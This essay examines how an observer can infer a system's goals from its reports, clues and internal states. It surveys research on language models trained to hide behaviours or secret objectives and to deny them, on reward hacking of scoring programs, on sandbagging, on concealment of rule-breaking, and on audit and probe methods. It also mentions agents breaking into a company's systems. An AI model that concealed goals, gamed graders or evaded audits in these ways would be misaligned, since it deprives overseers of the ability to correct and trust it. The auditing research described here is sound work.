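Suppose a robot has a favourite spot along a ten-metre wall, and every spot is equally likely to be the favourite. An attendant decides where to put the robot, and prefers a spot one metre further from the door than the robot's favourite. Each loses the square of the distance between the robot's final position and the one they prefer. If the attendant believed exact reports and added a metre, the robot would name a spot one metre nearer the door than its favourite. The attendant would then add two metres, the robot would adjust its report again, and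 exact reports would soon be useless.

A vaguer report can remain truthful. Suppose the robot says only "near" if its favourite spot is in the first seven metres, or "far" if it is in the last three. On hearing "near", the attendant takes the middle of that stretch, 3.5 metres, adds one, and puts the robot at 4.5. On hearing "far", the attendant puts it at 9.5. These two positions are equally far from a favourite spot at seven metres. For any other favourite spot, the truthful report puts the robot closer to it than the false one would, so the robot never gains by lying.

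If *a* is the difference between what the attendant and the robot want, the boundaries between the intervals follow the rule

mᵢ₊₁ = 2mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ − 4a

This makes each interval 4a shorter than the one before it, which limits how many can fit on the wall. With a difference of 10 centimetres, the robot's reports can distinguish up to seven intervals. With 50 centimetres the limit is three, and with one metre it is two. From 2.5 metres upwards, the whole wall is a single interval and the report carries no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

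"Far" narrows the robot's favourite spot to a three-metre stretch, while "near" leaves seven metres. The robot would like the attendant to think it wants to be near the door, so "far" goes against its interest and deserves more weight.

Unlike the attendant, an observer who asks a system about its goal usually doesn't know how much their wishes differ, because the difference depends on that goal. A system whose goal conflicts with the observer's has a reason to deny the conflict, and a harmless system would honestly say that there is none.

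### When silence is informative

Sometimes the robot can show the observer something it can't fake, such as a sealed log of its trips. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to Grossman and Milgrom, who both wrote in 1981 about speakers who can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose four robots have logs that record 0, 10, 20 and 30 visits to room B. The observer doesn't know which robot is which, and every robot wants the observer to think it seldom goes there. If all four hid their logs, the observer would assume the average of 15 visits for each. The robots with 0 and 10 visits do better by showing their logs. A silent robot must then have 20 or 30 visits, an average of 25, so the robot with 20 also does better by showing its log. Only the robot with 30 visits has reason to stay silent, so the observer can infer its count without seeing its log.

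Inferring a robot's goal from its silence works only if every robot has a log and the observer knows it does. Showing the log must have no downside for the robot, and forging one must be impossible. All the robots must want to move the observer's belief in the same direction and must expect the observer to be suspicious of silence. Relaxing even one condition can weaken the inference a great deal. Suppose the corridor robot wants to prove that it is bound for A, which it could do by showing a genuine work order for A. A robot bound for B has no such order, so it always stays silent. If robots bound for A never lost their orders, silence would prove that the robot was bound for B. If 30 per cent of them have lost theirs, silence raises the probability of B only from 0.10 to 0.27.

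Few systems can prove a goal in this way. A log proves where the robot went, and a work order proves what somebody told it to do, but the robot can say "I want to go to A" whether or not it is true, and the observer can't verify it.

### Honest reports that are wrong

A speaker with no reason to lie may still be wrong about itself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their responses. People were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, of their own response, or of the link between the two. In the best-known case, shoppers compared a row of identical stockings and chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson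 concluded that people explain their responses with general theories about what is likely to cause them, and that an onlooker could use the same theories just as well.

If that is how the robot answers, its sincerity doesn't help the observer. Suppose every robot in the building believes that robots on this corridor usually go to B, and says "B" for that reason. Robots bound for A then say "B" as often as robots bound for B, so the observer is again in the situation described in the bottom row of the table, even though no robot has lied.

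Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one of the experiments showed that people did have some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case look for introspection in the wrong place. People can also know what they want without knowing why. A shopper may be right about which pair she prefers without knowing that its position influenced her preference, and an observer trying to identify her goal mainly needs to know the preference.

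Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people can keep track of even that. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to point out 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment ended. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped faces did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion from those they gave for faces they had chosen.

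Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and don't mention it. They asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a screen. In eight of 30 trials, they replaced the chosen picture with the other one and showed it for five seconds before asking for an explanation. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps immediately. They reported more after the experimenters told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, which brought the total to 92 per cent. Ten people reported nothing during the experiment but later picked out the swapped pairs about as well as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. People's pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report, which is evidence they could hardly control.

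Someone who notices the swap and explains the picture anyway is playing along rather than mistaken about her own choice. The experiment shows that an observer can easily mistake a false report for an honest error when the speaker knows better but sees no point in saying so. It doesn't show that people in the earlier study noticed the card trick, since they saw different pictures under different conditions.

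### Interpreting words, beliefs and desires together

The observer has so far assumed that "B" means the south room. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, so the interpreter can't work out either without the other. Davidson's solution is a principle of *charity*, under which the interpreter chooses meanings that make the speaker right about most things.

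David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974 and gave desires a larger role. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. The solution should give Karl beliefs and desires that someone with his history could reasonably have and that make sense of what he does. It should also make him generally truthful in his own language.

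The corridor robot presents a small version of this problem. It turns north and says, "I'm going to B." At least four interpretations fit.

| What "B" means | What the robot wants | What the robot believes | What kind of answer this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north room | The north room | Nothing false | True, but easy to misread |
| The south room | The north room | Nothing false | A lie |
| The south room | The north room | That its own goal is the south room | An honest error about itself |
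| The south room | The south room | That the south room lies to the north | True about its goal, wrong about the way |

In the example of the mouse on the ice, an observer could explain the same behaviour by a different desire if they also assumed a different belief. Asking the robot about its goal adds evidence, but the observer must then also work out what the answer means. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that every reward fits every policy still applies, because the robot's policy includes what it says. A planner that turns any reward into the observed behaviour can also produce the observed answers. The observer can't use the robot's report as an independent basis for inferring its beliefs and desires, because interpreting the report already requires assumptions about both.

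Those assumptions can still have good support. Suppose the robot says whether "B" is locked on 20 occasions, and every statement is true if "B" means the south room. If the two doors lock independently and each is locked half the time, the chance that all 20 statements would also be true of the north room is about one in a million. But if the robot's map labels the north room "B", the observer should swap the two probabilities in the top row of the first table. The answer "B" then raises the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.994.

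The phrase "my goal" is harder to interpret than the word "door", because the observer can't look at a goal. The observer can compare the phrase only with the robot's behaviour, and had to ask about the goal because that behaviour was unclear. It is also less safe to be charitable and assume that the robot is telling the truth, because a robot that wanted to hide only its goal would still have good reason to be truthful about doors.

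### Asking language models about preferences they have learned

Researchers can check a language model's answer by training a preference into the model and then asking about it, which the observer in the corridor can't do.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height, and used them to decide 50 example choices. The models saw the choices but never the weights, and couldn't guess the weights from what people usually like. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

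In separate conversations, researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before they learned those weights. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

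Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and followed one through training. Early on, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A system can therefore act on a preference well before it can describe that preference, and during that time a false report needn't be a lie. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never to describe their new preferences accurately.

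A report can also be right by coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of the choices and the reports. They measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters (0.34 on average, where 1 means identical) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). A report that shares a cause with the choices is more likely to stay accurate when the preference changes.

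Some self-reports do follow such changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that became harmful through training rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings changed back after retraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on insecure code could say that its code was insecure. However, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that this self-knowledge is domain-specific, so a model that is right about its code may be wrong about something else.

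### Reports about ordinary behaviour

Models are much less accurate about tendencies they weren't recently trained to have. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact questions.

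Even that small improvement wasn't self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's own behaviour at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the models seem to have answered from a general theory, in this case about AI assistants. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was that models understated harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's frontier models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

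*AgentHabit* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. It asked 14 models to choose the option that best described what they usually did in everyday tasks. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. But the study didn't compare these answers with answers to a question about AI in general. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of themselves correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

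These findings are compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' results. Random weights make a general theory useless, and Blandfort and Pawar's extra questions measure how much a general theory can do, so both methods isolate what a system's report adds about that particular system. The reports added a good deal for preferences that researchers had recently trained in, and almost nothing for ordinary behaviour. An observer who asks about a goal that nobody deliberately trained in should probably expect something closer to Blandfort and Pawar's results, although *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had trained on that behaviour.

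### Models with a reason not to tell

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly promoting one country's interests. After the initial training, many readily admitted the behaviour, so the researchers trained them not to, and they then confessed much less often. Before this extra training, a denial would have been decent evidence that a model had no such behaviour, but afterwards it is much weaker evidence because the models that have the behaviour deny it too.

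Other researchers have tried to reverse this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on hundreds of models with known behaviours. Adding it to a new model makes that model describe what it has learned. With the adapter, an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 59 per cent of the time, with ten guesses per attempt, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. They also tried the adapter on a model from an earlier audit that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the program that scored its answers. The model admitted 16 of the 52 behaviours that served this objective, up from two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a behaviour nobody had trained into it directly. But the model never mentioned the objective itself, so even an observer who believed all 16 admissions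 would still have had to infer it.

The adapter also produces false admissions. With it, two models that had learned to underperform on purpose said something to that effect in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but so did other misaligned models in 15.8 per cent of theirs. The ratio is about 2 to 1, so an observer who gave a model a 0.10 chance of underperforming on purpose would raise that to about 0.19 after one such answer.

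In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) got far better results in an easier setting. They used only 770 short examples to train GPT-4.1 to make factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They then gave it secret objectives, such as getting a user's email address, with strict orders not to reveal them. The original model denied having any secret objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1 per cent of the time. An admission was therefore nearly 100 times as likely when the model had a secret objective as when it did not. But the model could read these objectives in its instructions, and Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for objectives acquired in training, which a model may be unable to put into words.

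In another experiment, Li and colleagues used questions that the model consistently got wrong. Much of the effect remained when they trained the model to call an answer false if it believed the answer was false, but most of it disappeared when they trained the model to give the correct verdict against its own beliefs. The model had apparently learned to say what it believed, which prevents lies but can't correct mistaken beliefs.

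Another approach is to change the incentives. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training in which a model gives its answer and then a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting a broken rule doesn't reduce that reward, so for that one message the model's incentives match the listener's. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4 per cent of cases. However, these confessions concern what the model did, and it may be harder to say what it was trying to achieve.

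A model that gives a false report may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had used to test lie detectors, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore built 13 models that state the hidden fact in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that did read it scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie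 detection. Davidson's interpreter faces a similar difficulty.

### When a report makes a goal known

People often learn each other's goals by asking. Someone who hears a colleague say that she is going to the post room believes her, and is usually right to. She has no reason to mislead anyone, people are seldom wrong about where they are walking, and both of them know which room is the post room. An observer can learn a goal from a report when there are equally good grounds for ruling out a lie, an honest mistake and a misreading.

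Confirming what the behaviour suggests takes less evidence than overturning it. If the corridor robot had said "A", and its answers were right 95 per cent of the time for both goals, the probability of A would have risen from 0.90 to 0.994. An answer of "B" would make the observer 99 per cent sure of B only if robots bound for A said "B" no more than about once in a thousand times. To be reasonably confident that the rate is that low, the observer would need about 3,000 trials with robots bound for A and not one false "B". The trials would also have to resemble the present case, including what the robot stands to lose by telling the truth. Such trials are seldom possible when the goal is one that would make the observer lock the door.

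A report that the observer doesn't trust can still be useful if it suggests a goal that was missing from the list. The observer of the mopping robot had 24 recorded moves and no idea what they were for. If the robot says it is mopping the floor, the observer can add that goal to the list and see how well it predicts those moves. The back-and-forth movement, which looked like a string of mistakes for a robot heading to A, B or C, is what a mopping robot would do.

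## Reading clues the system does not control

A robot that says it is mopping may be lying, but a wet floor behind it gives the observer another reason to believe it. A mopping robot wets the floor as part of the job, not to send a message, and a robot with another goal would have to make an extra effort to wet it. A *clue* is evidence about the goal that the system doesn't control, or that would be harder to fake under one goal than under another. The observer weighs a clue in the same way as a turn or an answer. But a system that is hiding its goal can choose words that are equally likely under every goal, and it can't easily make a clue equally likely under every goal.

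### When a cost makes a signal believable

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be credible when it is harder for some people to send than for others. The employers in his model can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see how long she studied. If studying is harder for less productive people, a long enough education shows that an applicant is productive, even if it taught her nothing useful.

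Suppose the observer of the corridor wants to lend a master key only to robots bound for room A. The key is worth 12 units of battery charge to any robot, and the observer offers it to those that first wait in A for t minutes. For each minute of waiting, a robot bound for B loses 3 units, while a robot bound for A loses only 1, because it can do some of its work there.

A robot bound for A comes out ahead if 12 − t is positive, so it will accept any wait below 12 minutes. A robot bound for B comes out ahead if 12 − 3t is positive, so it will accept any wait below 4 minutes. If the observer asks for 3 minutes, both kinds of robot wait and the observer learns nothing. If the observer asks for 5, a robot bound for A gains 7 units, while a robot bound for B would lose 3 and doesn't bother. In general, the wait separates the two kinds when

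V_B / c_B < t < V_A / c_A

where V is what the key is worth to a robot with each goal, and c is what a minute of waiting costs it.

A large loss per minute isn't enough to separate the two kinds of robot. If both lost 3 units a minute, no length of wait would tell them apart. The signal can also fail if the prize is big enough. If a robot bound for B could use the key to lock everyone else out, and that was worth 40 units to it, it would wait for up to 13 minutes, longer than any robot bound for A would accept. The observer usually can't rule this out in advance, because the key's value to a robot depends on the goal the observer is trying to infer. Each honest robot also loses 5 units to prove something that was already true.

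### Side effects, spending and obstacles

Side effects cause problems for the efficiency principle, but they make good clues. Someone who pours tea may not care about warming the mug, but a warm mug is evidence that somebody poured tea. A robot that hides its destination may overlook its wheel tracks or power consumption. If the robot knows that the observer is using such clues and can easily change them, they lose much of their value.

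The resources a system uses to get a result put a lower limit on how much it values that result. Suppose a robot uses 9 units of charge to reach A, because the passage has a steep ramp, and only 2 to reach B. If it climbs the ramp, it must value being in A at least 7 units more than being in B, provided it knew about the ramp and planned well. Using resources on a convergent subgoal, such as getting a bigger battery, is less informative because that subgoal helps with many different goals.

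A system's response to an obstacle can reveal its goal even if the observer didn't put the obstacle there. Suppose the robot has turned north, so the probability of A is 0.90, and then finds a cleaner's trolley in its way. A robot bound for A looks for another way round eight times in ten. A robot bound for B that turned north by mistake looks for one only one time in ten. If this robot looks for another way round, the odds on A rise from 9:1 to 72:1, a probability of 0.986.

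Weak preferences are easier to see when acting on them requires no sacrifice. The language model that sometimes made a detour for a useless key was also tested on grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. Arghal and colleagues found that it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of these runs, compared with 17 per cent in the earlier grids. An observer who looked only at grids where the key required a detour would have underestimated the model's preference for it.

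### One cause, two clues

Suppose robots bound for A carry a heavy load 80 per cent of the time, and robots bound for B do so 20 per cent of the time. The observer can't see the load, but notices deep wheel tracks and high power consumption. Each clue appears with 90 per cent of heavy loads and 10 per cent of light ones.

The chance of deep tracks is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for a robot heading to A and 0.26 for one heading to B, so the tracks favour A by about 2.8 to 1. Power consumption alone gives the same ratio. An observer who multiplies the two ratios gets 8.1 to 1, which puts the probability of A at 0.89 if A and B were equally likely beforehand.

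But both clues are evidence about the goal only because they are evidence about the load. The chance of seeing both is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65 for A and 0.17 for B, so the correct ratio is 3.8 to 1 and the probability of A is 0.79. Even weighing the load directly would give odds of at most 4 to 1. With ten such clues, all pointing to a heavy load, careless multiplication would give odds of about 35,000 to 1, while the correct odds would still be just under 4 to 1.

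To avoid this mistake, the observer has to write down what might have caused each clue and multiply likelihood ratios only for clues that are independent once the goal is fixed. This is harder when the observer doesn't know how the system works, because a common cause they miss can make weak evidence look overwhelming.

### Looking inside the robot

The robot's memory is also a clue, if the robot can't rearrange it for the observer's benefit. The observer could try to infer the robot's destination from it in three steps.

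1. Train a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something about a system from its internal states. The observer records the robot's memory on 200 trips with known destinations, trains the probe on 150 of them and checks it on the other 50.
2. Use the probe to predict behaviour. On new trips, the observer reads the memory before the robot reaches the fork and predicts which way it will turn.
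3. Alter the state. The observer replaces the values that the probe reads as "A" with values it reads as "B", and sees whether the robot now turns south.

If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time for both rooms, it can raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.95 while the robot is still in the corridor. But the robot may keep a copy of its work order for the records and never use it. The probe could read that copy and predict nearly every turn, even though changing the copy would not change where the robot went.

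A failed alteration is also hard to interpret. If the robot stores its destination in three places and follows the majority, changing one copy has no effect, even though the robot uses all three. And if the probe has learned to read the steering command instead of the destination, that command causes both the probe's reading and the robot's turn, so the observer shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

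The probe also can't identify a goal that was missing from its training data. If the training trips were all to A or B, it will label a mopping robot "A" or "B".

### A language model's map of its grid

Arghal and colleagues tried all three steps on GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floor to mazes. The researchers recorded the model's activity at three of its layers, which are successive stages of its computation, just before and just after it reasoned in writing about its move. They then trained a probe to identify what was in a square from this activity and the square's coordinates.

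On grids 11 squares across, a probe that could only take weighted sums of the model's activity identified 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly, and a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent. The network's map was blurred, in that it tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover but the next move was easier to predict. The best probe for plans predicted that move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing.

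Next, the researchers worked out the best moves on the recovered map. On average, these included 82.5 per cent of the model's moves, and 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. This supports the idea that an inaccurate map explains many apparent mistakes, but some of those matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real grid also matched slightly more of the model's moves than the recovered map did, at about 87 per cent. The recovered maps matched more than the real grid only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also allows more moves to count as correct.

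They altered the model's state by making a second version of each grid, with the model or the goal in a different place, and copying the model's activity on one version into its run on the other. Copying one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers always did. In a control where both versions called for the same move, the model made that move all 144 times. So the information that guides the model seems to be spread across its layers, like the destination that the robot stores in three places. But copying every layer is close to showing the model the other grid, so it is weak evidence about where that information is.

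The probes found the model's belief about where the goal square is. A model that had to avoid that square would need the same belief. In this experiment, the observer could tell seeking from avoiding because the prompt contained the instructions. Finding a goal that nobody has disclosed is harder.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send the model messages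 did not.

Some observers could thus infer the model's goal, while another observer of the same model could not. The training data may have been enough without the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference. Also, only one team had to rely on messages, and its failure would be unsurprising even if such teams succeed half the time.

In later audits, internal evidence helped with some models but not others. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, an automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent without looking at internal states. Tools that read or changed internal states helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from documents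 describing it. With the models trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour, the investigator did slightly worse on average using these tools than using chat alone.

In some of these failures, the investigator had good evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A tool found activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never thought of the goal that would explain this activity.

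Researchers have also looked for information that a model has but denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer as if the user were a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Signs of the hidden fact appeared in the model's internal activity even during the denial. Reading that activity helped a second model guess the user's gender, though the best questioning methods helped more.

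In all these studies, the researchers had planted the secret themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at behaviour nobody had planted. For example, a model called Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They then asked other models to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activity had helped in audits of planted behaviours, but they didn't improve these predictions.

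The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. One tool described such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately let the predictors read internal states but not alter them, so their result is a fair test of the first two steps but does not test the third. The result also suggests that planted behaviours may leave unusually clear traces.

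Goyal and colleagues measured how far internal access, data and computing capacity can substitute for one another by training probes with different amounts of each. Access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies in four language models, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. For kinds of lies the probes hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but larger probes still did. Data and capacity mattered more than access for estimating how differently a simple classifier treated two groups.

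Outside observers may have little access to any of these. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days and seven agreed questions, and couldn't query the main model involved.

### Objections to looking for goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness depends on the observer's frame, and they also doubt that an observer can find goals by looking inside a system. Different systems may pursue cheese by completely different internal means, and a single system may have several, so a probe that works on one mouse may be useless on another. An observer can train a new probe for each system, as Arghal and colleagues did for theirs, but this requires examples in which the system's goal is already known. It also doesn't help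 if the system represents the goal differently in a new situation.

They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, so none of its internal states represents cheese. That is right, but an observer may still predict the mouse's behavior better from its internal state. If someone puts yellow soap in the maze, an observer who has read "something yellow" will predict that the mouse mistakenly goes to the soap, unlike an observer who attributes the goal of cheese.

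Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tested whether a probe could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither simple nor more flexible probes did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, but grant that their choice of probe may explain the failure. The result bears only loosely on the experiments above, which probed a system's activity while it was working. Raw weights are harder to compare, because rearranging a network's units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. It is also a stretch to call sorting points into two classes a goal.

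Their most interesting objection cites work by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice represented how far they had got through a task, without needing to represent the goal itself. But an observer can also identify a goal from a representation of progress. If a number in the corridor robot's memory falls from 2 to 1 in the north passage and rises from 2 to 3 in the south passage, it is probably the number of steps left to A. Arghal and colleagues could read their model's distance from the goal to within about three steps.

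*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. For instance, an observer might change the robot's count and see whether the robot restores it. This would answer the worry about unused copies, but the observer would still need to know what the robot was counting.

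### Can two systems behave alike and want different things?

Suppose two robots always go to A. One has a map and plans a route to A. The other has a table that lists a move for every position in the corridor, with no mention of A.

On the behavioural view, a goal summarises what a system would do in every possible situation, so two systems that would always act alike have the same goal. Its supporters point out that observers attribute goals mostly to predict behaviour, such as whether a system will do harm. They agree that looking inside a system is often the best way to find out what it would do, but they don't think the internals define its goal. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that even a purely structural definition would constrain how the system behaves.

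On the structural view, a goal is something inside the system that causes its behaviour. A bridge is safe if it stays up, but an engineer who wants to know whether it will stay up next winter inspects the metal for rust. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives an example from computing. Some abstract machines have only one possible next step at each point, while others can have several. A machine of the first kind can imitate one of the second, so that its behaviour fits the description of the second kind even though its mechanism is of the first.

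For the two robots, the answer depends on which situations count. If builders move A's door, the robot with the map will find the new one and the robot with the table will walk into a wall. Their full policies were never the same, so on either view they can have different goals. An observer who has seen them only in the old corridor can't tell which robot is which. If the robot with the map finds the new door 90 per cent of the time and the other robot finds it 10 per cent of the time, the observer can give either robot only a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Looking inside a robot changes that estimate to 90 or 10 per cent, so on either view the observer has a good reason to look.

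The views conflict only over systems that behave identically in every situation. Defenders of the structural view reply that a table covering every possible situation would be impossibly large, and that such a remote case shouldn't decide what "goal" means. But a robot with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner doesn't need a large table. If it wants to stay out of A, it behaves exactly like a robot that wants to be in A and plans well.

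If an engineer repairs the reversed planner, the robot will start to avoid A. An observer who had correctly read the robot's stored goal would have predicted this, but one who knew only its policy would not. A defender of the behavioural view can consistently say that the repair created a new system with a new policy, and that nobody had mispredicted the old one. Someone who will only ever watch the robot can therefore ignore the difference between knowing its goal and knowing only its policy, but it matters to anyone who plans to repair the robot, retrain it or move its memory into another machine.

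## When no finite procedure settles the goal

An observer who can't open up the robot can only watch and test it, and only for a limited time. The mathematician Edward Moore worked out in 1956 whether enough testing would at least reveal the whole policy of a machine with a finite number of internal states.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

Moore's machine takes one input at a time, changes its internal state by fixed rules and produces an output. An experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but can't look inside. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart.

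For any machine and any experiment that lasts k steps, we can build a second machine that copies the first but also counts its steps and does something else at step k + 1. The two machines behave identically throughout the experiment. In the corridor, a hundred trips to room A fit both a robot that always goes to A and one that goes there a hundred times and then goes to room B.

Moore also showed that one test can destroy the evidence another test would need. Suppose the robot wants to be in just one of the three rooms and has enough charge for a single trip. The observer can unlock one room. If the observer unlocks A and the robot waits in the corridor until its battery dies, it wanted B or C, but the observer can no longer find out which. For any two of the three goals, some test distinguishes them, but no test on one robot distinguishes all three. An observer with a second, identical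 robot could unlock B to find out whether the goal was B or C.

A limit on the robot's memory changes the first result. Suppose the observer knows that the robot has at most ten internal states, follows fixed rules, and gets the same readings on every trip. By the start of the eleventh trip, the robot must have started two trips in the same state. From then on it can only repeat earlier trips, so ten trips in a row to A prove that it will always go to A. A robot that switched to B after a hundred trips would need at least 101 states to keep count.

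If the readings can vary, the observer needs more tests. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently, they do so on some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs. An observer who can restart the robot could therefore try every sequence of that length. With ten states and two possible readings, there are 2¹⁹ sequences, or 524,288. With twenty states, there are about 550 billion.

The observer can't learn the limit on the robot's number of states from testing, because by Moore's theorem any test results that fit a machine with ten states also fit one with a thousand. The observer has to get the limit from other information, such as the size of the robot's memory chip. Even after using that limit to establish the robot's whole policy, the observer still needs an assumption about the planner to infer a goal.

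### Watching and asking

Trying every sequence is a crude way to learn what a machine does. Computer scientists call Moore's kind of machine a *finite automaton* and have studied how quickly someone could learn one by watching it, and how much asking questions helps.

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that learning a rule from observation alone can be infeasible in practice. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which Alice publishes a program that anybody can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can run the program herself to produce as many pairs of original and encrypted messages as she likes. A fast way to learn Alice's decryption rule from these examples would let Eve read Alice's messages, so no such method exists if the encryption is secure.

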